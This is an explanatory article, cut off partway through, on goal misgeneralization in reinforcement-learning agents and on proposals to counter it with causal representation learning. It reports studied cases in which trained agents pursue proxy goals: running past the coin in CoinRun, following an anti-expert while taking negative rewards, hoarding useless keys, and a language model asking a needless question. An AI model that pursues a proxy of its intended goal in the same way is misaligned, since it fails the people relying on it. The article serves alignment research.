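# Would causal representations prevent goal misgeneralization in AI agents?

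## What are goal misgeneralization and causal representations?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system trains on a correct reward and does well, but under changed conditions turns out to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The system still steers, plans or answers about as well as before, but towards the wrong goal. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover, from raw inputs such as images, the variables that produced those inputs and the cause-and-effect relations among them. Some researchers have suggested that causal representations could remedy goal misgeneralization. If an agent's internal description of the world separates what causes reward from what merely occurs alongside it, the agent should be less prone to pursue the wrong goal.

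### A coin in a corridor

Much of the work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the current state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

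In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and moves one cell left or right at a time. Only touching the coin gives a reward, which is 10, and the episode ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5. In every training episode, the coin is in cell 5. Getting the coin is the intended goal, the one the designer meant the training reward to make the agent pursue. Reaching cell 5 is a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it in other situations. An agent with either goal takes two steps right and gets the reward of 10, so the designer can't tell from its score which goal it has.

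Now put the coin in cell 1. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and the situations that come later. An agent that goes for the coin takes two steps left and gets its 10. An agent that goes for cell 5 walks right exactly as before and gets nothing. The reward function is the same one throughout, and it was correct throughout. (The corridor is a boiled-down CoinRun, the video game in which Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, watched trained agents run to the end of a level when the coin was somewhere else.)

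An agent can also fail after a shift because it no longer does anything sensible. For example, it might shuffle between cells 2 and 4 forever because the new picture confuses it. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. In a 3D world full of obstacles, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know at the start, and during training it learns to follow an expert bot that does know. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swap the expert for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully round the obstacles and takes one negative reward after another, even though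 it can observe its past reward. Following the anti-expert takes the score well below zero, whereas standing still or acting at random would usually score 0 or 1.

A wrongly specified reward is also a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designer of the corridor had set a reward of 10 for reaching cell 5. An agent that walked past a relocated coin to get there would be doing what was rewarded, and the fix would be to write a better reward. That fix isn't available in goal misgeneralization, because the reward was already right. The agent with the spheres was rewarded for visiting spheres in the correct order, never for following anyone, but it earned those rewards by following. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that optimising an objective R in training does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue R rather than some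 proxy for it.

Shah and colleagues also offer a definition that applies outside reinforcement learning. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning from scratch. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional, and it may classify some cases unexpectedly. For example, if a corridor agent that had learned to walk right took as long to learn to walk left as a new agent would, the definition would count its failure to walk left as a lack of capability rather than as goal misgeneralization.

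The definition of goal misgeneralization concerns only behaviour, and does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal or anything like a desire. The causal proposal concerns the agent's internal representations, so even if an agent represents the coin accurately, we can't conclude that the problem is solved unless the agent also goes to the coin.

### What makes a model causal

A statistical model captures how some variables predict others as long as conditions stay the same. Predicting what happens when somebody changes something requires more than correlation. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which set out the research programme, illustrates this with storks. The number of storks predicts birth rates across European countries reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

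A causal model supplies the extra part. It consists of variables, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and a mechanism for each variable. Schölkopf and colleagues write the mechanism as an assignment, X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents" in the graph) and U_i for random influences that the model leaves unexplained. For the corridor, let C be the coin's cell, X the cell where the agent ends up, T whether it touches the coin, and R the reward. When the coin lies at one end, four assignments are enough:

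- C := 5 (in training)
- X := whatever cell the policy leads to
- T := 1 if X = C, otherwise 0
- R := 10 × T

The graph has arrows from C and X to T, and from T to R. The positions of the coin and the agent together determine whether the agent touches the coin, and touching it causes reward.

An intervention, written with the do-operator, sets a variable or changes its mechanism from outside. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody makes X equal x. Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with scurvy. The first quantity describes the health of the sailors who ate fruit, who may differ from the rest in other ways, and the second describes the health of the crew if all of them had to eat it. To compute the second from a causal model, we replace the assignment for X with X := x and run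 the remaining assignments unchanged. An intervention can also be "soft", altering a mechanism without fixing the variable at a constant. Choosing a policy is a soft intervention because the action still depends on the state.

Moving the coin is the intervention do(C = 1). In training, an agent that ends at cell 5 gets 10 with probability 1. After do(C = 1), that probability is 0. An agent that touches the coin gets 10 with probability 1 in both cases.

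The corridor differs from the stork example because the agent's position is one of the causes of touching the coin. As long as the coin stays put, going to cell 5 does produce the reward. But with C fixed at 5, the rule "touch if X = C" reduces to "touch if X = 5", so the two rules make the same predictions in every training episode. They also make the same predictions for every experiment the agent could run by walking, because walking changes X but never C.

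A torch on the wall would be a purer correlate, meaning a feature that predicts reward in the training data without causing it (also called a "spurious" or "distractor" feature). Suppose the level's designer picks an end for the coin and always hangs a torch above that end. The torch then predicts where the reward is, but removing it doesn't change the reward. The designer's choice of end is a confounder, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Economic development may be the confounder in the stork example. A confounder is most harmful when nobody has recorded it. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from data on storks and births alone whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or a third factor brings both, because all three explanations can produce the same joint distribution.

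### Finding the causes in raw inputs

Causal models might be expected to help under distribution shift because of a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues call independent causal mechanisms: the mechanisms that generate the data neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. Their example is altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distributions differ because the two countries have different spreads of altitudes, but the way altitude affects temperature should be nearly the same in both. A model that stores the distribution of altitudes separately from how temperature depends on altitude can therefore reuse the second part when it moves from one country to the other. A model that instead stores the distribution of temperatures and how altitude depends on temperature has to relearn both parts.

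From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. The corridor fits this hypothesis. For an agent whose moves ignore the coin, the joint distribution splits into P(C) · P(X) · P(T | X, C) · P(R | T), and moving the coin changes only P(C). If an agent had stored only a direct link from its own position to reward, that link would reverse, because cell 5 would no longer give reward and cell 1 would. The example illustrates the argument for causal representations, which is that knowledge stored in causal pieces should mostly survive the kind of change that makes a proxy goal diverge from the intended one.

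So far the variables were given. An agent in a real game gets pixels, and no pixel is labelled "coin position". Schölkopf and colleagues treat the observation as an unknown function of hidden causal variables, X = G(S_1, …, S_n), where X now stands for the whole image. The task is to recover the S's and their mechanisms from the image. In one design they sketch, an encoder compresses the image into a few numbers, a middle part passes those numbers through structural assignments like the ones above, and a decoder rebuilds the image. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the reconstruction error. A causal representation is an internal description, learned from raw inputs, whose parts correspond to causal variables and mechanisms. One sign of a good causal representation is that a small event changes only a few of its variables. When a finger moves and a cube falls, many pixels change,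 but only the positions of the finger and cube change in the causal description.

Learning to reconstruct the data isn't enough to identify the causal variables. If all the data come from one fixed distribution, infinitely many sets of hidden variables fit equally well, and only further assumptions or further data can favour the causal set. The shifts and interventions in the data determine which variables a learner can recover and how finely it can divide them. Schölkopf and colleagues also note that researchers don't agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and that even in the cases researchers understand, the algorithms often scale badly. They consider the alternative of training one huge model on many interventions and hoping that it generalises. They concede that bigger models on bigger datasets often win on benchmarks in the short run, but argue that nobody can check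 in advance whether the data were diverse enough, and that if they weren't, the error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large.

### The proposal to use them against goal misgeneralization

The most direct statement of the idea is *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization*, a post by Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He wrote it for a research contest on goal misgeneralization, which had an extended deadline of 1 May 2023 (*Announcing AI Alignment Awards*). The post is a research plan of a few pages and reports no experiments.

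Moreno Casares's plan is to model human preferences causally and leave the rest to ordinary deep learning. He doubts that an agent that models everything causally would work. He focuses on preferences partly because nobody can observe them directly, so they can act as a confounder, as he explained in an online exchange about his research. In the corridor, an agent might learn by watching a person repeatedly walk to cell 5. The person's wish for the coin explains both the walking and the satisfaction at the end, but a learner that records only positions will attribute the satisfaction to the cell.

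He expects several benefits from a causal model of preferences. An agent with one could ask for demonstrations in situations that separate features that usually occur together. For example, it might ask the person to play once with the coin in cell 1. The model could represent its uncertainty through its unexplained variables and unobserved confounders. It could transfer what it had learned to an environment with the same structure but different statistics, where he thinks robustness to shift would follow naturally, provided the mechanisms have not changed. It could also learn from a lot of unlabelled data and a few labels, and people could inspect it.

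He concedes that the methods are immature and perhaps too expensive, and that finding causal structure is hard even for a learner that already has the right variables. He also concedes that better causal learning might do more for AI capabilities than for safety, and that an agent that has learned what people prefer might not act on it. No method can separate perfectly correlated features, so he hopes at most that a small amount of new data will allow a quick correction once the correlation breaks. The corridor has this problem because the coin is always in cell 5. By the plan's own account, then, causal learning doesn't help an agent there if it sees only the training episodes. Any protection must come from requesting different episodes or adapting quickly after the correlation breaks.

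As a modest first step, he proposed to test how well the best existing methods infer a person's reward from that person's behaviour in small grid worlds, and then to run them on the published examples of goal misgeneralization.

A later post, *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), makes a related argument as part of a broader case. It argues that designers will end up training on proxies for what people value, and that the correlation between proxy and value may break in new conditions. Someone who knew which mechanisms stay the same in the new conditions might be able to predict how it will break. The post says only that it is conceivable that causal tools could formalise some versions of this argument. In the post's argument the training signal is itself the proxy, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training signal is correct, but the reasoning about broken correlations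 still applies.

### Three places for causal structure

"Give the agent causal representations" can mean at least three things. *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf) describes learning "policies, representations, or dynamics" that do not depend on spurious correlations. A slightly different division is more useful for questions about goals.

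Causal structure can be part of the state representation, which is the agent's description of its present situation. In the corridor, the agent would encode its own cell and the coin's cell as two separate quantities. A poorer encoding might have a single feature for "near the right-hand wall, with a coin".

A causal representation can be part of the agent's world model, which predicts what follows from each action. For the corridor, a causal world model encodes that a step right adds one to the agent's cell number, that the coin stays where it is, and that the agent touches the coin when both are in the same cell. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives an example of what happens without such a model. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that trained agents learn to locate the ball from the paddle's position. When the opponent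 is hidden, which should make the game easier, the agents perform worse. By the definition above, this looks more like lost capability than a wrong goal, since the agent may well still be trying to return the ball. The example shows that a causal error can arise in a part of the agent unrelated to reward.

The third place is the reward model, or more loosely the agent's goal. A reward model is a learned function that predicts reward, and developers often fit it to human preferences. In the corridor, a causal reward model predicts a reward of 10 from touching, while a shortcut model predicts it from cell 5. Moreno Casares's plan targets the reward model, while much of the technical work on causal representations concerns the other two places. Some agents don't have all three. A reinforcement learner that adjusts its policy directly, without any model of the environment, has no separate component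 that predicts reward, and whatever goal it has is spread through the policy.

Whether an agent represents the cause of reward, whether it predicts reward from that cause, and whether it pursues that cause are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. An agent could encode the coin's cell accurately and predict correctly when it will touch the coin, yet still expect the reward of 10 to come from cell 5, because nothing in training contradicted that. Even an agent that predicts reward from touching the coin might not use that prediction to choose its actions.

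## Why do agents learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

The corridor agent's failure isn't surprising, because it gets no evidence that the coin matters. But agents trained on thousands of different levels of richer games can fail in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports four experiments with video games adapted from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. In each experiment, the researchers trained an agent on one version of a game and tested it on another in which a pattern from training no longer held. The agents saw only the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

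### Four experiments with video games

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent and found that it scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. It probably bumped into the coins it did collect on its way. The agent in the original experiment missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

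In the second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the upper right corner.

In a variant of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position was no longer a clue. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape it had been trained on. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things.

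The last game has keys and locked chests. The agent gets reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, even though the delay lowered its discounted reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

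It takes some judgement to decide whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or just blundering. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. The first assumes that the agent is seeking a goal, and averages over possible goals. The second assumes that it follows a fixed rule mapping what is in front of it to a move, and averages over possible rules. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test and its path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. For a path to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule one. For an agent that got lost, the figures were 72 and 69, so the fixed-rule explanation fit better. The calculation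 quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers relied on watching the agents.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

Each of the four agents has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. To find out what the critic had learned in CoinRun, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

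They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stayed there or come back. Instead, every time the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right (n = 114). The critic's proxy goal was the wall, while the actor's was moving right.

This mismatch complicates the causal proposal because the critic is the part that predicts future reward. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues note that it could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. Correcting an agent's predictions might therefore not change its behavior.

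### What the gem result shows

The 89% figure may partly reflect how visible the objects were, not just a preference for colour over shape. The game shrinks its picture to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that this made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler 5 × 5 maze with objects redrawn in pure colours. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

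They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. This seems to be because the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can use either the red or the green grid to find a yellow line and get the same reward. An agent that uses the green grid will tend to go for a green line and overlook a red one.

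In a version with black backgrounds, roughly half the agents preferred red lines and half preferred green lines. How much an agent preferred green to red explained about half of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Other factors also played a role, since one agent preferred green lines most, then red lines, then yellow gems. But much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of input channel, and retraining with another seed could change it.

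### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

- The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions, and after a shift it simply fails.
- There must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the test.

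Both conditions are easy to meet, and most realistic tasks probably meet them. Even then, an agent could still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

The paper gives two reasons why this bias may favour a proxy. First, the proxy may use simpler features, or features that suit the network better. "Keep going right" is presumably easier to learn than recognising a small coin anywhere on the screen. Second, the proxy may be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. Keys may have become a goal for this reason, since the agent picks up keys on the way to every reward. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced people who care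 more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments didn't vary simplicity and density separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Early goals persist and block later ones

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the bias more systematically. The researchers trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a new goal object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor object that gave no reward. The researchers then tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. These objects included one colour and two shapes never used in a training goal.

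An agent trained on red crosses has no information about whether a red ring is better than a blue cross, so it might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, where a larger gap between two objects' scores meant a more reliable preference. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even though training did nothing to make them coherent.

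Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour in the preferences of the 108 agents trained without distractors. The agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which mostly went for red. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. They connect the importance of shape with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But the agents that chose the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, so the type of network doesn't by itself determine which feature an agent prefers.

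Agents trained on one goal and then another kept much of their preference for the first goal's features. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed only a weak preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross cared much less about crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

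Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. In its simplest form, the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal object raises the values of that object's features by an amount proportional to (1 − τv), among other factors, where τ is a constant. The increase shrinks to nothing as v approaches 1/τ. For a simple example, suppose that 1/τ is 8, all features start at 0, and colour and shape learn equally fast:

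| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 6 | 4 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, the red cross is already worth 4 because it is red. Its value needs to rise by only 4 more points, which red and cross share equally. Cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, while diamond keeps all of its value even though it no longer brings any reward.

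The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. Its average error in predicting the agents' choices was 0.151 (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction), compared with 0.368 for a uniform guess. A version that ignored the first training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so order has an effect but explains little of the variation in choices.

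The study used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and a single seed per agent. Because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than the results for individual agents.

### When the data never separate the goals

These results involve two sources of error. One is that the training data may never separate the intended goal from the proxy, as in CoinRun and the corridor. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. If all the training levels are non-distinguishing, which goal the agent learns depends only on the learner's bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a related condition,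 goal-environment ambiguity, under which two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknown variables and included questions about their values before the answer. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly. With no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question, then answer". The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which should have ruled out the needless question.

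### When the data separate the goals but the agent still learns the proxy

The learner can also settle on the proxy even when the data separate the goals. This can happen when the informative episodes are rare. Suppose the coin in the corridor is in cell 1 in one training episode out of 100 and in cell 5 in the rest. An agent that always walks right gets an average reward of 9.9, while a perfect agent gets 10. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it could easily stop at 9.9.

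Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. With rewards scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the total reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible score training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy scores well enough for training to stop but pursues the proxy wherever the agent is later used. In the corridor, α and ε are both 0.01. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy, but the cheese experiment suggests that it can, since the mouse kept using location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied a little in training.

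Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is a more interesting case because the informative experience wasn't rare. The agent gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields give no reward, but each one destroys a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so concentrating on shields made sense. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, didn't have this problem.

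The 25-step agent got reward for eating apples and none for picking up shields, so its experience was enough to learn what gives reward. But a policy that always preferred shields did well in those short episodes, so training put little pressure on the agent to behave differently. Data can be sufficient to identify the reward without determining which policy the agent will learn. Keys and chests is similar, because picking up a key never gave reward either.

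### Which of the two a causal representation could address

If the data never separate the goals, a causal representation can't identify the right one, as Moreno Casares concedes. Separate variables for colour and shape, for example, might stop the gem agents from depending on an arbitrary colour channel, but they wouldn't reveal whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines. A causal representation would change the agent's inductive bias, and the new bias might happen to favour the intended goal, for example by making objects easier to learn about than places. The protection would then come from the designer's assumptions about what rewards usually depend on rather than from anything the agent had discovered.

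The case for causal representations is much stronger when the training data show which goal is correct. In Monster Gridworld, a reward model built on separate variables for apples, shields and monsters could learn from the 25-step episodes that apples give +1 and shields give nothing. A causal world model could learn that shields help only by destroying monsters. An agent that planned with both models should switch to apples once the monsters were gone, even if it had never been in that situation. This is a prediction, since Shah and colleagues didn't test such an agent. An agent that adjusts its policy directly, instead of planning with its models, could still learn to prefer shields.

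Informative episodes are harder to learn from when they are rare. A learner that looks for a rule without exceptions would reject "cell 5 gives 10" after one episode with the coin in cell 1, but a learner that minimises average error could ignore that episode. If rewards are noisy, both learners might mistake the exception for noise.

Brown and Young's results suggest that timing also matters. In their model, once familiar features give a goal object most of its value, training adds little value to new features. If agents with causal representations learn similarly, a variable for the true cause of reward may have little effect when the agent acquires it after learning a proxy.

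## What data separate the cause of reward from its correlates?

A reinforcement learner seems well placed to get training data that show which goal is correct, because it acts instead of just watching. Deng and colleagues point out that an agent learning from its own current behaviour estimates p(r | s, do(a)), the probability of reward r when it takes action a in state s. Each action is an intervention, so the agent can't confuse the action's effect with the effect of whatever led somebody else to choose it.

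But the do-operator applies only to the action. The agent observes the state, whose features can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the agent. Deng and colleagues describe a recommendation system trained in a setting where the items people click on always have clickbait wording. It may learn to recommend clickbait, and then make mistakes when the wording changes. The corridor agent has the same problem, because it can change its own position but not the coin's.

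*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) models this problem formally and illustrates it with a self-driving car. In training, traffic is heavy by day and light at night, because hidden factors such as human activity affect both brightness and traffic. In the model, a policy sets each action regardless of the hidden factors, so every action is an intervention. But brightness and traffic stay correlated, because steering doesn't change how many people are out. A car that has learned to expect an empty road in the dark may fail on a busy night.

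### How many informative levels are enough?

If the coin is in cell 1 of the corridor in 2% of episodes, an agent that always walks right loses only 0.2 reward per episode on average, which seems like very little pressure to learn the right goal.

In CoinRun, however, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained this way ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often, and that larger shares of such levels helped further. Varying the layouts alone had not been enough to prevent this behavior. Agents probably lost even less reward by ignoring the coin than they did in the corridor, because an agent running right sometimes hits a randomly placed coin by accident.

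The maze experiment was less encouraging. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This happened even though the cheese was away from the exact corner in most levels for every region size above 1, compared with only 2% of levels varied in the coin experiment. Those maze levels probably did little to contradict the proxy, since an agent could go to the upper right, look for cheese nearby, and collect the full reward every time. A coin in the middle of a level contradicts "keep going right" much more directly. The number of varied levels may therefore matter less than how much the two goals differ in them, although the games also differ in other ways.

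The share of levels needed to separate the goals varies by task, so 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world tasks and varied the share of levels that could distinguish the goals between 0.001% and 10%. They first trained agents on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, a method called domain randomisation. In the task where the cheese was usually in a corner, and in a version of keys and chests, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the task where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

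### Why extra information can mislead an imitator

Most work on causal errors in agents began with imitation, where the learner has demonstrations but no reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. It describes two networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One sees only the road, and the other also sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both predict the expert's actions well, but the second drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

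Relying on an irrelevant input is usually harmless as long as its correlations persist, but an imitator's own actions change what it sees and can break those correlations. When the expert drives, the brake light is often on because the expert braked a moment ago and is still braking. An imitator that has learned to brake only when the light is on won't start braking, because the light doesn't come on until it brakes.

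De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs. Two tasks were simulated control problems, MountainCar and Hopper. The other three were Atari games, with the previous action shown as a number in the corner of the screen. The imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, imitators trained with the number predicted expert actions better than those trained without it, but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network given the car's past path predicted the expert's behavior better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

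Further analysis of the same demonstrations doesn't separate causes from correlates. In MountainCar, the irrelevant input shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two true causes (0.377) and slightly less than the other (0.707). A standard method for finding causes checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. Here the inputs carried almost none (0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the irrelevant input), because the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the method would classify none of the three as a cause.

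### Testing candidate causes by acting on them

De Haan and colleagues' solution has two stages. A candidate causal graph G is a list of n zeros and ones, one for each input, where a 1 means that the input influences the expert. There are 2ⁿ such graphs, and a single network learns a policy for all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Multiplying X ⊙ G sets an input to zero wherever G is 0. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked input from a real zero. Training uses a randomly chosen G each time. For a car with two inputs, a pedestrian and a brake light, the network contains one policy that uses both inputs, one that uses only the pedestrian, one that uses only the light, and one that uses neither.

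The second stage finds the right graph by intervention. In one version, the learner runs the policy for one graph, records the episode's total reward, and repeats this with other graphs. It fits a weight to each input based on how much using that input raises the reward, and then tries promising graphs more often. The car that relies on the light gets low reward, so the light's weight falls. With 30 inputs, the learner has to fit only 30 weights to search more than a billion graphs. In the other version, the learner finds the situations where its policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

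After tens of episodes of running policies in MountainCar and Hopper, the learner found the correct graph and performed almost as well as an imitator without the misleading input. GAIL, a competing method that matches the expert's overall behaviour, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Running policies improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched an imitator that used compressed images without the added number. Asking the expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

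The method depends on having suitable variables. Scrambling the MountainCar inputs so that each one mixed several quantities lowered the average reward from −137 to −145 with the first version and from −140 to −165 with the second.

These failures aren't all goal misgeneralization, since a car that never brakes has arguably lost a capability. More importantly, they differ in which data can separate the cause from its correlate. Letting a different policy drive changes the brake light's relation to the road, which can expose the light as a correlate. In the corridor, running different policies can't separate the coin from cell 5, so someone has to change the starting state.

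*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of change. Experimenters can usually choose the state in which an episode begins, and the paper's algorithm uses this to decide which inputs to hide from an imitator. It needs no further questions to the expert and no causal graph in advance. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, and intervening on the starting state lets it hide more of the other inputs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues applied it to two simple control tasks.

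*ReCCoVER* (2022) describes a related method for detecting causal confusion in reinforcement learners that have finished training. The method changes one feature in an important state and compares the agent with policies that trained on only some of the features. If the agent does badly and one of these policies does significantly better, the method reports causal confusion. In the corridor, the right change would be to move the coin to cell 1. But the method could still miss the problem, because the comparison policies would also have trained only with the coin in cell 5 and might fail too.

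### Rewarding an agent for finding its own errors

An agent could also seek out informative situations. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) gave an agent an extra reward for experiments that expose errors in its causal model. In their grid world, the agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three maps, it usually has a key by the time it eats, so it tends to learn a causal model in which the key raises its health. The researchers also made the agent sometimes see food where there was none, which made seeing food a less reliable clue. To expose the error about the key, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

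The researchers define the correct causal graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst policy:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the error of graph G on data that policy π collects. A graph that works only while the agent carries a key has a large error under a policy that eats without one. In practice the method alternates between fitting a graph and training an agent to challenge it. The researchers tried three rewards for the agent:

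- The "edge" reward tests one arrow in the graph. If the model claims that keys raise health, the agent gets reward for having many keys and low health.
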